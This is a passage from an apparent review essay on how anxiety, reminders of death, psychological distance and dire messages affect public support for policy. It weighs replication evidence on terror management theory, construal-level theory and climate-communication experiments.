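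Anxious people watched slightly more television news but knew less about Afghanistan, Islam and Osama bin Laden, which counts against affective intelligence theory. Going from low to high anxiety reduced the probability of answering at least three of four questions correctly by 17 percentage points. Anxiety may make people look for information but also make it harder to absorb.

In the survey, people in the north-eastern states perceived more threat than people elsewhere, and those in the New York area were more anxious. Knowing someone who had died or been hurt in the attacks raised anxiety more than it raised perceived threat. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) found a similar pattern in the national sample that Lerner and colleagues used. People living within 100 miles of the World Trade Center gave higher estimates of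 terrorist risks, but not of everyday risks such as other violent crime, which makes it less likely that people near New York are simply more fearful in general. But the actual risk may also be higher near the site of an attack, so part of the difference could be a reasonable judgement rather than a psychological effect of distance.

Frightening news coverage can add to the effect of the threat itself. In *The Politics of Threat* (2010), the political scientist Shana Gadarian used survey data and an experiment and found that television news about terrorism pushed people who were already worried towards more hawkish foreign policy, particularly when it came with frightening pictures. Pictures and sound also made a difference in Brader's experiment, where the argument stayed the same.

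### Reminders of death

Psychologists have offered a very different explanation of why Americans rallied to President Bush. Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski developed terror management theory in the 1980s. They proposed that people protect themselves from the terror of knowing they will die by believing in something that will outlast them, such as a religion, a nation or a set of values. A reminder of death should therefore make people defend that worldview, for example by favouring those who share it and condemning those who attack it.

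In a typical experiment, one group writes about what will happen when they die, while another writes about something else, such as dental pain. After a short distraction, everyone answers questions about politics or judges someone who has praised or insulted their country.

The theory is more pessimistic than affective intelligence theory about warnings of mass death. It predicts that such warnings will make people cling to their existing loyalties. Critics of extinction warnings about AI have drawn on this idea.

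Landau and colleagues applied the theory to Bush in *Deliver Us from Evil* (2004), which reports four studies. Reminders of death or of the 2001 attacks increased support for him and his counterterrorism policies. In the final study, before the 2004 election, thinking about death made people more favourable to Bush and less favourable to his opponent, John Kerry. Landau and colleagues concluded that fear of death increases the appeal of charismatic leaders.

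The wider literature once looked very strong. A 2010 meta-analysis by Burke, Martens and Faucher covered 277 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.35, or a d of about 0.75. If the true effect were that large, an experiment would need only about 30 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Many Labs 4, a large replication project that Klein and colleagues published in 2022, repeated a 1994 experiment in which American students thought about death and then judged the writers of two essays, one praising the United States and the other criticizing it. The project found no sign that reminders of death made students favour the pro-American writer, whether or not the laboratories had followed advice from the original researchers. The published analysis covered 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants, enough to detect an effect a fifth as large as the average in earlier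 studies.

In 2020, Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, who defend the theory, responded to an earlier version of the analysis by arguing that the project had departed from its own plan by including laboratories with too few participants. When they left those laboratories out, they found the predicted effect among the ones that had followed the original researchers' advice. Haaf and colleagues then repeated the analysis under many combinations of exclusion rules, and most of these gave evidence against the effect. In two further experiments, published in 2022, Sætrevik and Sjåstad also failed to find effects of reminding people of death.

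Landau and colleagues' results are much less convincing now that Many Labs 4, a large study using the same kind of reminder of death, has failed to find its basic effect. Many Labs 4 did not test support for a president, however, and nobody can now recreate the mood of 2004. The health evidence does not support the theory either, since Tannenbaum and colleagues found no clear backfire even from the messages about death that should have provoked the most defensiveness. So there is little reason to expect a warning to fail just because it mentions death.

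### Whichever protection is on offer

A simpler explanation for Bush's support is that he was in charge and promising to keep people safe. Albertson and Gadarian (2015) generalize this idea in *Anxious Politics*. They argue that anxious people want protection and look for it by seeking information, trusting people who seem able to help and supporting policies that seem likely to work. They tested this in seven studies on disease, terrorism, immigration and climate change.

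Albertson and Gadarian made people anxious in several ways. In some studies, they asked one group to list their worries about a subject and another to list their thoughts about it. In others, they showed people frightening news reports or campaign advertisements. They tested the materials beforehand and found, for instance, that a smallpox outbreak worried people more than bubonic plague did. Some materials also aroused other emotions, such as sadness at the smallpox story and anger at advertisements against immigration, so the researchers used statistical models to estimate how much of the materials' effect was due to anxiety. These estimates are weaker evidence than the randomized comparisons, because the researchers randomly assigned the materials, not the emotion.

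In the disease studies, anxious people trusted doctors and federal health agencies more. Their trust did not fall in any institution Albertson and Gadarian asked about, including the tax authorities and the central bank. People who had read about a smallpox outbreak were also more likely to support the measures health agencies had designed to contain one.

People worried about terrorism supported hawkish policies like those of the Bush administration. Albertson and Gadarian think this was because Bush's policies dominated the debate and few Democrats or journalists at first argued strongly for anything else, not because fear makes people conservative. They also point to cases where threats helped the left. Days after the 2004 Madrid bombings, Spanish voters elected a socialist government that had promised to withdraw troops from Iraq. The Great Depression brought liberal governments to power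 in the United States and Sweden, but conservative ones in Britain and Australia.

Albertson and Gadarian give three reasons why a policy might count as protective: it may actually reduce the danger, political leaders may present it that way, or few people may be offering an alternative. Only the first depends on whether the policy works. Anxiety therefore gives an advantage to whoever has a plausible remedy ready, especially when nobody else has one. In a 2016 article that drew on the book, Gadarian and Albertson warned that politicians may be too eager to raise alarm and tie it to remedies they already prefer.

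In the river town, a flood might raise support for a levee, but it might equally raise support for moving houses off the flood plain or for a politician who blames the town upstream. A campaigner who frightens people without proposing a specific policy could end up raising support for something other than what they want.

Health researchers studying efficacy asked whether people believed in the remedy that a message recommended. In politics, several remedies usually compete, and people may believe in more than one. Albertson and Gadarian expect worried people to support a policy when they think both that it would work and that the government could carry it out. A law that experts consider excellent could therefore lose to a worse one that people can more easily imagine the government enforcing.

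### Threats that the parties dispute

Albertson and Gadarian distinguish unframed threats from framed ones. Nearly everyone accepts that an unframed threat, such as a smallpox outbreak, is harmful, and the public becomes anxious without much help from politicians. Immigration and climate change are framed threats, because politicians have to explain why these are dangerous and their opponents deny it.

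Anxious people tend to turn to the party with the stronger reputation for handling a framed issue. When they were anxious, both Democrats and Republicans in the immigration studies trusted Republican politicians more and Democratic politicians, including President Obama, less.

Democrats' views on immigration policy depended on where their anxiety came from. Those who had listed their own worries about immigration ended up closer to anxious Republicans than to other Democrats. But those who watched advertisements with evocative images and scary music did not become more supportive of restrictions. Albertson and Gadarian suggest that people resist when they notice someone trying to persuade them. If so, a news report or a worried friend might persuade supporters of the other party more effectively than a campaign's own advertisement.

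Party loyalty affected learning too. Anxious people of both parties chose to read more threatening stories about immigration, but only the Republicans were more likely to remember those stories and agree with them. This is hard to reconcile with affective intelligence theory's general claim that anxiety makes people set party aside, although Albertson and Gadarian allow that it might do so briefly. They found that anxiety had similar effects on both parties mainly when a threat was new and nobody was openly using it to persuade.

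Climate change is the only clearly long-term threat among the four. Among both Democrats and Republicans, people who were anxious about it were more supportive of policies that Democrats backed, such as stricter fuel efficiency standards. But in this study Albertson and Gadarian measured people's existing anxiety rather than inducing it, so they could not show that anxiety caused the support.

Among the four cases, the immediate threats of disease and terrorism moved people of both parties, while the distant threat of climate change divides them. Distance may not explain this difference, because frightening advertisements about immigration failed to change Democrats' views on policy, even though its supposed harms, such as crime and competition for jobs, are near at hand. This suggests that disagreement between parties can block a warning even when the threat is immediate. To find out whether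 distance also matters, researchers would need to study a threat unlike any of the four, one that is distant but accepted by both parties, such as an asteroid due in seventy years.

An immediate threat can also become politically disputed. In *How Anxiety and Crises Change Our Political Behavior*, a Niskanen Center podcast episode from March 2020, Albertson and Gadarian said that Americans facing an infectious disease seek information, trust experts and want protective policies. Within months the parties were fighting over masks and closures. A campaigner who hopes to win support for a policy just after a disaster may have little time before people start responding as partisans.

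It is also unclear how long the anxiety itself lasts. Albertson and Gadarian measured people's views soon after making them anxious and did not measure them again. Worry about terrorism clearly persisted in the population. In *How anxiety about terrorist attacks could change our politics*, Gadarian and Albertson (2015) report that 49% of Americans were somewhat or very worried that they or someone they loved would become a victim, even before the November 2015 attacks in Paris. But those Americans had seen other attacks on the news in the meantime, so the figure does not show that one frightening event or message has a lasting effect.

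Warnings about distant and abstract threats may also be harder for people to check than warnings about immediate ones. Albertson and Gadarian cite a mathematical model by Lupia and Menning (2009) in which politicians can raise false alarms when citizens have no way of learning whether the threat was real. Lupia and Menning expect this to happen most with distant, abstract or ambiguous threats. If an official says that the river will flood by Friday and it stays low, the town will trust her less next time, but nobody can check a warning about 2070 in time to hold it against her. An honest official who gives the 2070 warning can't point to a correct prediction to persuade sceptical residents.

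## The view that distant and abstract dangers leave people unmoved

A resident of a river town might trust an official who warns of a flood in 2070, accept all her figures and still be largely unmoved. Many psychologists would expect this response, and some think it helps explain why voters and governments neglect slow or unprecedented dangers. The most influential explanation, construal-level theory, attributes the response to distance, but the theory did badly in a very large test that appeared in April 2026. Other explanations have more to do with whether people have experienced a danger or can imagine it.

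### Distance and the loss of detail

People directly experience only what is here and now, so they have to form a mental picture of anything else. Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, who developed construal-level theory, propose that this picture becomes more general as the thing gets farther away. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a wedding. A year ahead, a guest will think of well-dressed people and the value of celebrating a couple's love, but the day before, she will think about what to wear and how to get there from her hotel.

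This would be a sensible way to think, because the details of a wedding may change but its purpose probably will not. Trope and Liberman expect all four kinds of distance to work the same way. They also expect the reverse, that thinking about something in general terms makes it seem farther away.

This theory needs two more assumptions to explain why voters are unmoved. The first is that concrete images upset people more than abstract ideas do. Suppose a flood next month makes a resident picture water coming under her kitchen door, while a flood in 2070 makes her think of "environmental damage". The image will probably upset her more than the phrase. The second assumption is that feelings drive support for policy. If they do, she will be keener on a levee against next month's flood than on one against the flood in 2070.

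The theory could also imply that distance increases support for a policy. Liberman and Trope argued in 1998 that people planning for the distant future give more weight to how desirable something is and less to how feasible it is. Residents should then think of safety if their town plans to build a levee in twenty years, but of the tax bill and construction traffic if it plans to build one this spring. Campaigners who cite the theory to explain public indifference leave out this implication.

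Similar trouble arose in research on moral judgement. Construal-level theorists had reported that people judge wrongdoing more harshly when it is distant, supposedly because they think about principles instead of circumstances. When Žeželj and Jokić repeated some of this work in 2014, their results partly contradicted the originals. Eyal, Liberman and Trope tried to explain the new results within the theory in *Thinking of Why a Transgression Occurred May Draw Attention to Extenuating Circumstances*. As their title suggests, a person who asks why someone did wrong may find excuses for it. That is plausible, but if abstract thinking can make people either harsher or more lenient, the theory is much less useful for predicting how they will respond to a warning.

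### Learning fear from experience

The psychologist Elke Weber gave a different explanation in a 2006 article on why global warming "does not scare us (yet)". She distinguished between learning about a risk from experience and learning about it from a description, such as a table of probabilities. People learn fear from experience quickly and with little effort, but they have to reason their way through a description and may understand it perfectly without becoming alarmed. Weber argued that people take precautions because they worry, so they tend to neglect risks they know only from descriptions.

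In 2006, few people in rich countries had suffered harm that they could trace to global warming, and a slow change in the climate is hard to notice among ordinary changes in the weather. Weber's account also covers sudden but rare disasters. Most people who live on a flood plain go for years without a flood and learn not to worry. When a flood does come, they worry more than the risk warrants. In 2014, the economist Justin Gallagher found a similar pattern in American flood insurance. The number of households with a policy jumped in the year after a flood, then fell steadily back to its old level.

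Weber suggested making the consequences of warming vivid, for example by simulating its effects on places people live in or care about. But she warned of side effects. People may have a limited capacity for worry, so that alarm about one risk displaces alarm about another. They also tend to stop after taking a single precaution. In earlier research on farmers in the American Midwest, she had found that those concerned about climate change might change how they farmed or sold their crops, or press for government action, but rarely did more than one of the three. A farmer who responds to a frightening leaflet by buying an irrigation system may feel that he has done his part and never write to his representative.

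In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed a closely related idea, the availability heuristic, which holds that people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked 152 people about five consonants, including K, that appear more often as the third letter of an English word than as the first. Of these people, 105 thought the first position was more common for most of the letters, presumably because "kitchen" comes to mind more easily than "lake". By the same reasoning, a flood that everyone in town remembers will seem likely to happen again, while a danger with no examples will seem unlikely even if there is a good argument for expecting it.

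The examples do not have to be first-hand. Gallagher found that insurance purchases also rose, by about a third as much, in places that had stayed dry but were in the same television market as a flooded community. People can also make up for a lack of examples by imagining the harm, if it is easy to imagine. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested this in 1985 by telling students about a disease that was spreading on their campus. Some students read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others read about obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the disease made it seem more likely to students given the familiar symptoms and less likely to those given the obscure ones.

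The disease was equally near for everyone in that experiment, so distance can't explain the result. The students seem to have taken the difficulty of picturing an inflamed liver as a sign that they would not get one. A campaigner who asks people to imagine a danger without precedent may run into the same problem, although the experiment measured belief in a risk and did not involve policy.

### When everyone would die

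Warnings of human extinction raise a further difficulty, because much of what would be lost lies in the far future. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of humanity is smaller than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone, because if everyone dies there will be no future generations.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a set of studies with about 2,500 British and American participants, Schubert, Caviola and Faber investigated whether the public shares Parfit's view that extinction is uniquely bad. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They then asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Only 23% of those who read the basic version chose the difference between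 the second and third, the answer that treats extinction as uniquely bad.

Changes to the scenario raised this share considerably. It was 44% when the victims were zebras and 47% when the catastrophe left people sterile instead of killing them. It rose when the researchers asked participants to consider the long-term consequences, and reached about three quarters when the researchers told them that humanity would otherwise go on to a far better future. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people normally focus on the immediate death and suffering. When nobody dies, or when something reminds people of the future, more of them count the generations who would never live.

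This is good evidence that one distant part of the harm leaves most people unmoved unless someone points it out, but it doesn't show that they are indifferent to extinction. The participants thought that humanity should prevent it, and eight billion deaths should be enough to justify a law even for someone who doesn't think about later generations. The finding matters more when policies compete, for instance when a government has to choose between reducing a small risk of extinction and a larger risk of a catastrophe that most people would survive.

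### Four experiments in 78 laboratories

Hundreds of experiments seemed to support construal-level theory, and a 2015 meta-analysis by Soderberg and colleagues found medium-sized effects. But most of the experiments were small, and few researchers had tried to repeat them. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) repeated two experiments on likelihood with 115 and 120 people, up from 20 and 34 in the originals, and found no effect. Replication Index's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022), a post on a blog about the reliability of psychology, predicted that a much larger replication then in preparation would find effects below 0.2.

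Calderon and colleagues reported the results of that project in 2026. Laboratories in 27 countries and regions recruited 11,775 people, with a median age of 20, and randomly assigned each of them to one of four experiments. The task was much the same in all four. Participants saw a list of everyday actions and chose between two descriptions of each. For "locking a door", they could choose "putting a key in the lock", which describes how a person does it, or "securing the house", which describes why. Their score for abstract thinking was the number of "why" descriptions they chose.

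In each experiment, half of the participants imagined the actions as near and the other half as distant:

- Time: they would do these things tomorrow, or next year.
- Space: they would do them in a new home just outside their own city, or in one far away. In Gothenburg, the distant home was in Kiruna, over 1,200 km to the north.
- Social relation: someone like them would do them, or someone unlike them. A British woman of 24 might read about Hannah, who was 26 and shared her interests, or Paul, who was 44 and did not.
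- Likelihood: they would do them while helping a friend to move house, which would happen only if the friend got a job. The friend thought the chance of this was 95%, or 5%.

The experiments on time and space closely followed two well-known studies. Calderon and colleagues found no suitable study to follow for the other two experiments, so they adapted the same method. In the table below, a positive d means that distance made people choose more "why" descriptions, as the theory predicts.

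| Kind of distance | Original d (participants) | New d | 95% confidence interval | New d after adjusting for how pleasant the descriptions were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 (32) | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Space | 0.55 (68) | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Likelihood | none | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Social relation | none | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 | 0.006 |

Only time had a detectable effect in the predicted direction. People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 "why" descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.09 for people who imagined tomorrow. This difference was small and inconsistent across the list, with five actions showing a clear effect in the predicted direction and five showing a clear effect in the opposite direction.

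The result for social relation, which appears to contradict the theory strongly, probably comes from a flaw in the task. Before the experiments began, a reviewer pointed out that the "why" descriptions tend to sound nicer. Calderon and colleagues asked other people to rate the descriptions, and the "why" ones did score about 0.7 standard deviations nicer. Participants apparently gave the nicer descriptions to Hannah, who was like them, and not to Paul. After the researchers adjusted for this, the effect of social distance fell to almost exactly zero, which is still not what the theory predicts.

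The median experiment in the earlier literature had only 70 participants and could reliably detect effects of about 0.68 or more. If the true effects are as small as the new estimates, many of the earlier successes were probably due to chance, questionable analysis or journals' preference for positive results. Maier and colleagues (2024) reanalysed Soderberg's data, corrected for such biases, and found that the average effect of distance on abstract thinking was close to zero.

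### The dispute over the replication

The journal also published a commentary defending the theory, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. It mainly argues that the project fell short of established standards of psychological research. According to the commentary, many participants did not pay attention, some were not native speakers of the language they read, and some translations lost the intended meaning. It also argues that the descriptions of near and distant events were confusing, weak, or different in how pleasant they sounded as well as in distance.

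Inattention can't explain most of the gap between the old results and the new ones. About 17% of participants, and 21.5% in the experiment on time, failed a question about what they had just imagined. When Calderon and colleagues excluded them, the effect of time was still 0.08, although the confidence interval now just included zero. Some who passed may also have paid little attention, but if half of all participants had ignored the instructions completely, an original effect of 0.92 would still have been about 0.46.

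The results also count against the objection about translations. If poor translations had hidden a real effect, the effect should still have appeared in countries that needed no translation, such as the United States, which alone had over 2,500 participants. Calderon and colleagues found no sign that effects differed by country or language, and effects varied between laboratories no more than chance would produce.

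The defenders have a better case when they question whether participants felt the distance. Calderon and colleagues checked this by asking participants how close or distant the situations seemed, and found very large differences, from about 1 standard deviation for time to about 2 for likelihood. But each participant rated a situation from an experiment they had not taken part in. The ratings therefore show that next year seems farther off than tomorrow when people are asked about it, but not that people had next year in mind while choosing how to describe brushing their teeth.

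A stronger way of inducing distance might therefore produce a larger effect, and some evidence suggests that it does. In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood had students at a Californian university select the date one day or one year ahead, then spend a minute imagining their lives on that date. They preregistered their analysis and excluded students who failed attention checks, leaving 485. These students chose more "why" descriptions for the distant date (d = 0.28, confidence interval 0.10 to 0.46). But Sánchez and colleagues also list an unpublished 2009 experiment with 897 people that found an effect in the opposite direction (d = −0.18).

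The defenders make a similar claim about time. They say that a reanalysis of some of the project's data and a new study of their own both show an effect. In the replication, Calderon and colleagues also found an effect, of 0.12 after adjusting for how pleasant the descriptions were. Most likely, temporal distance makes people think slightly more abstractly, by perhaps 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, and the original estimate of 0.92 was far too high. The evidence for the other three kinds of distance is much weaker.

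It is also unclear whether the task measures abstract thinking well. Calderon and colleagues had tested five measures, and only this one changed as intended when they directly asked people to think more abstractly or more concretely (d = 1.42). They concede that it covers only part of what the theory means by abstraction, since it deals with purposes and means but not, for example, with how broadly people group things into categories. A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, raises further questions about design and measurement, and recommends that researchers consider how to revise theories as evidence accumulates instead of declaring them successes or failures.

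Other researchers have tested a wider sample of the literature. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference abstract from the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science (SIPS), describes attempts to replicate 20 randomly chosen published studies, with 6,513 people in all. Nineteen failed to replicate, and the average effect was equivalent to a d below about 0.2. This makes it harder to attribute the multilab result to one faulty task, though a conference abstract gives little detail for judging the work.

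### Distant threats without the theory

The multilab replication does not show that people care as much about distant threats as about near ones. Its participants imagined brushing their teeth and painting rooms. They did not read about any danger, and nobody asked them what they feared or which laws they supported. Calderon and colleagues say that they were testing whether distance makes people think abstractly, and that its effects on behaviour were outside the project's scope.

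Distance could reduce support for a policy without making people think about the threat more abstractly. A man of 60 may care less about a flood in 2070 because he expects to be dead by then. His daughter may suspect that the forecast is wrong, or that a richer town will be able to build a better levee in 2050. The replication does undermine the claim that distance automatically makes people think about a threat more abstractly and therefore feel less about it. Campaigners, who often present that claim as settled psychology, should stop doing so.

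There is little direct evidence that distance lowers support. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with imaginary floods, whether the flood would come in one year or ten mostly made no detectable difference. Experiments that try to make climate change feel nearer test the same idea more broadly.

The arguments from experience and imagination hold up much better because they never depended on construal-level theory. They concern threats that are abstract because they have no familiar example, whereas abstract thinking in the theory means thinking about an action's purpose instead of its details. They also imply that a campaigner should show people something similar that has already happened, instead of emphasizing that the danger is coming soon or to this town.

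Weber's argument is incomplete, because people also fear things they have never experienced. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic summarized surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards. Respondents wanted the strictest regulation of the hazards they dreaded most, which were typically those that seemed uncontrollable, deadly and potentially catastrophic. Nuclear weapons and reactor accidents ranked high on dread, though hardly any respondents could have been harmed by either. These correlations show that people can want strict regulation of a danger outside their experience, but not that a message can create dread where there is none.

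People could imagine a nuclear war without having lived through one because they had seen pictures of what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. An entirely new danger has no such pictures. If Weber is right, its first well-publicized disaster should raise concern more than any rewording of warnings would. That concern should then fade if nothing similar follows, as it does after floods.

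## Climate change: making the threat nearer or more frightening

Weber suggested in 2006 that campaigners show people what global warming would do to places they care about. Many have tried, and researchers have probably run more experiments on climate messages than on messages about any other long-term danger. The experiments test whether people respond more when climate change seems nearer, and whether they turn away when a message is too dire. Campaigners often merge these questions, but how near a threat seems and how frightening it is can vary separately. For example, news that the local cherry trees now flower two weeks early makes climate change seem near but frightens few people, while a forecast of mass starvation overseas in 2100 is frightening but remote.

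### How distant climate change seems

The case for making climate change seem nearer depends on the assumption that people think it is far away. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed the literature in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* and found little support for this assumption. In opinion polls, most people said that climate change was already happening, and close by. If the review is right about the polls, most people already believe the message that climate change is "here and now". Van Valkengoed and colleagues also concluded that people who see climate change as more distant do not necessarily do less about it, and that making it seem nearer does not reliably lead people to do more.

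People can still feel distant from climate change in other ways. *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement*, a 2025 paper, notes that people tend to expect climate change to harm others more than themselves, and that Americans still think this although it has hit communities across their country. Someone can believe that climate change is happening now in their own country and still see it as affecting other people. *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change*, a 2020 systematic review, describes interviews by de Guttry and colleagues with 36 residents of North Frisia, on the German coast. The residents described climate change as both near and distant, in combinations that no single poll question could capture.

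According to *Climate Change From a Distance* (2019), several surveys have found that people who see climate change as more distant are less concerned about it. Seeing it as distant may reduce their concern, but their level of concern could easily affect how distant it seems. People who worry about the climate notice dry summers and early springs, and people who doubt climate change may call it distant because they don't think it will happen.

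### Experiments on place

Experiments can separate these explanations, but many early ones varied more than distance. For example, the local and global posters that Brügger and colleagues described showed different harms as well as different places.

In 2018, Schuldt and colleagues varied how near a climate threat seemed while keeping the harm the same. *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change* describes two experiments in which they used a visual task to make the Maldives, a group of low islands in the Indian Ocean, look relatively close. They hoped this would increase people's commitment and political support for action, but it did little to engage them, as the subtitle of their paper, *On the limits of localizing climate change*, suggests. Because the harm stayed the same, this was a cleaner test of nearness than the posters, but it was also a weak one, since the Maldives are still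 someone else's islands even when they look close. Wang and colleagues tested nearness more strongly, with floods in the reader's own county, but place still mostly made no detectable difference.

The distance of a threat may affect who responds to a message more than it affects the average response. *Their Economy and Our Health*, a 2020 paper on American opinion, cites research in which people read about the effects of climate change on public health. Liberals and conservatives disagreed more about policies to limit climate change when those effects were in a foreign country. If distant examples raise support on one side and lower it on the other, average support could stay the same while the gap between the two sides grows. Campaigners in a divided country might then have a reason to use local examples, even if these don't raise overall support.

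### Whether dire messages backfire

The best-known warning against frightening climate messages is probably the title of a 2009 paper by Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole, *Fear Won't Do It*. They asked people how various images of climate change affected them. Frightening images caught people's attention but generally did not make them feel personally engaged, while images connected with everyday life engaged them more. This is useful evidence of how people describe their reactions, but the study of smokers and drinkers showed that people can be wrong about which messages will persuade them, so an experiment is needed to test whether a message persuades.

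Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, offered an explanation of why dire messages might backfire. Many people believe that the world is basically fair and people get what they deserve. Global warming threatens this belief because its worst effects would fall on children, who did nothing to cause it. Readers can either give up their belief in a fair world or keep it by doubting the evidence for global warming. Feinberg and Willer predicted that the people who believed most strongly in a fair world would doubt the evidence.

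The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes the researchers' first experiment, which involved 97 Berkeley students. The students rated statements such as "I am confident that justice always prevails over injustice", which measured their belief in a just world, and then read a news article on global warming. The article gave everyone the same scientific facts, but for half of the students it ended with apocalyptic consequences and for the other half with possible solutions, such as new technology to reduce emissions. Students who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical about global warming, particularly if they believed strongly in a just world. Those with the same strong belief who read about solutions became less sceptical.

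The second experiment, described in Kaplan's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, had 45 participants, recruited online. Half unscrambled sentences like "Somehow justice will always prevail", which were meant to strengthen their belief in a just world, and the others unscrambled sentences like "Often, justice will not prevail". Everyone then watched two videos from the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group. One showed a train speeding towards a small girl, and the other showed anxious children imitating a ticking clock as they described the devastation to come. Afterwards, the group primed to believe in a just world was 29% more sceptical about climate change than the other group, and 21% less willing to reduce their carbon footprint.

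These experiments are poor evidence that scaring people about the climate backfires, though campaigners have cited them as proof. The two endings in the first experiment differed both in how frightening they were and in whether they offered a remedy. Willer and Feinberg later described both articles as dire, one "solvable" and the other "unsolvable". On that description, the experiment tested the effect of offering a remedy, and Witte's model, which does not involve justice, would predict much the same result. In the second experiment, everyone watched the same frightening videos, and the researchers randomly assigned only the sentences. The experiment could therefore show that belief in a just world makes people respond worse to such videos, but not that frightening videos do worse than gentle ones.

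Both samples were also very small. With about 22 people in each group, the second experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d was at least about 0.85, nearly three times the average effect of fear appeals in the health literature. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, a 2021 replication proposal, Willer, Abeles and colleagues themselves called the original studies underpowered and planned to repeat the work with 6,860 people, compared with 142 in the two original experiments combined.

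Keith Gaby, climate communications director at the Environmental Defense Fund, raised a different objection. He told Kaplan that strong messages help to activate people who already agree, and that one of the group's current advertisements, which used a child in a similar way, was a message to Congress rather than to the public. An advertisement that makes sceptics more sceptical could still be worth running if its supporters then telephone their representatives, but neither experiment measured this kind of effect.

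### Eleven messages in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), a much larger test by nearly 250 researchers, compared 11 interventions in a single experiment, using the same questions and the same kinds of people for each. The researchers collected the data in 2022 and 2023. Of the 83,927 people who finished the survey, 59,440 passed the attention checks and correctly completed a practice task, which left nearly 5,000 in each group. A twelfth group read a passage from Dickens's *Great Expectations* for comparison.

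Five of the interventions bear most directly on distance and fear:

- Reducing distance: people read about two recent disasters in their own region, such as Hurricanes Harvey and Irma for Americans. They picked out which parts of their lives climate change affects, learned that the correct answer was all of them, and wrote a few sentences imagining the consequences for their family and community as if they were happening today.
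- Dire message: people read, alongside pictures, that anyone who worries only about polar bears, glaciers and rising seas is "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible".
- Letter to the future: people thought of a child they knew who was under five, and wrote a letter for that child to read in about 2055, describing what they had done and wanted to do for the planet.
- Letter from the future: people imagined themselves in 2030 and wrote to their present selves about what they should do.
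- Successful collective action: people read about problems that groups had solved, such as the damage to the ozone layer, and about protests that had changed policy.

The other six messages told people that scientists agree about climate change, that public concern is growing, that more people in their country are concerned than they might think, that protecting nature is patriotic, that clean energy keeps their country's air and land pure, or that they should join in and work together.

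Vlasceanu and colleagues measured four outcomes.

| Outcome | How they measured it | Best intervention | Its effect (94% credible region) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Four statements, rated from 0 to 100 | Reducing distance | +2.3 points (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Policy support | Nine policies, rated from 0 to 100 | Letter to the future | +2.6 points (2.0 to 3.2) |
| Sharing | Willing or unwilling to post a climate fact on social media | Dire message | +12.1 percentage points (9.8 to 14.6) |
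| Tree planting | Pages of a tedious task completed, from 0 to 8 | None | No increase |

A credible region is similar to a confidence interval. Here it is the range that, according to the statistical model, has a 94% probability of containing the true effect.

The result for belief is the strongest evidence so far in favor of making climate change seem closer. The effect was small, but belief was already about 86 out of 100, which left little room for it to rise. Making climate change seem closer also increased policy support among people with moderate to fairly high belief (scores of about 35 to 90).

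It is less clear that distance was responsible. The intervention told people about named disasters and death tolls, corrected their quiz answers, and had them picture the harm in their own words. Each of these could raise belief alone. The intervention thus made the threat more concrete as well as nearer. Schuldt's experiments, which changed apparent distance and little else, were much less successful, so the concrete examples may account for most of the effect.

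The most effective intervention for policy support used a letter to get people to think about a world more than thirty years away. The letter made that world more personal, because a child they knew would be living in it, but it did not bring the harm any nearer. A campaigner who assumed that people can't think thirty years ahead, and so set the harm in the present, would have ruled out this intervention.

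### The dire message: more sharing, less work

None of the 11 interventions, including the dire messages, reduced average belief in climate change or support for climate policy. The groups were large enough that even a modest average drop should have been detectable, so Feinberg and Willer's warning about dire messages looks wrong as a general claim.

The average does not show an apparent backfire in part of the audience. In a further analysis, Vlasceanu and colleagues estimated how strongly people had believed in climate change before the experiment. The dire message appeared to reduce policy support among those who had started between 0 and about 65 on the scale. New York University's press release, *Psychology study unearths ways to bolster global climate awareness and climate action* (2024), calls these people sceptics, but the researchers used that term for people below 35. The message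 therefore also appears to have put off many who were merely unsure, the people a campaign would most like to win over.

This finding is less certain than the averages. The researchers didn't ask participants what they believed beforehand, so they had to estimate it from answers given after reading the messages. People who started below 65 were also a minority, since most of the sample was already convinced. Still, if the effect is real, it would matter for a law that needs votes from doubters.

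Sceptics who read the dire message became more willing to share climate information even as their support for policies fell. Both could happen partly because the information they could share was not about policy, so even someone who opposed carbon taxes could post it. It was a tip that giving up meat and dairy for two of three meals a day could reduce food-related emissions by 60%.

In the tree-planting task, people searched pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each completed page paid for a real tree. The dire message reduced the number of pages people completed, and so did the interventions that worked best for belief and for policy support.

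Vlasceanu and colleagues suspect that participants ran out of patience. The interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and participants had been told to expect a 15-minute survey. After adjusting for time, the researchers found that five of the shorter interventions, such as the statement that 99% of climate scientists agree, increased tree planting. But some of the longer ones still reduced it. A dire message might have persuaded some readers that a few trees could make no difference to an enormous problem.

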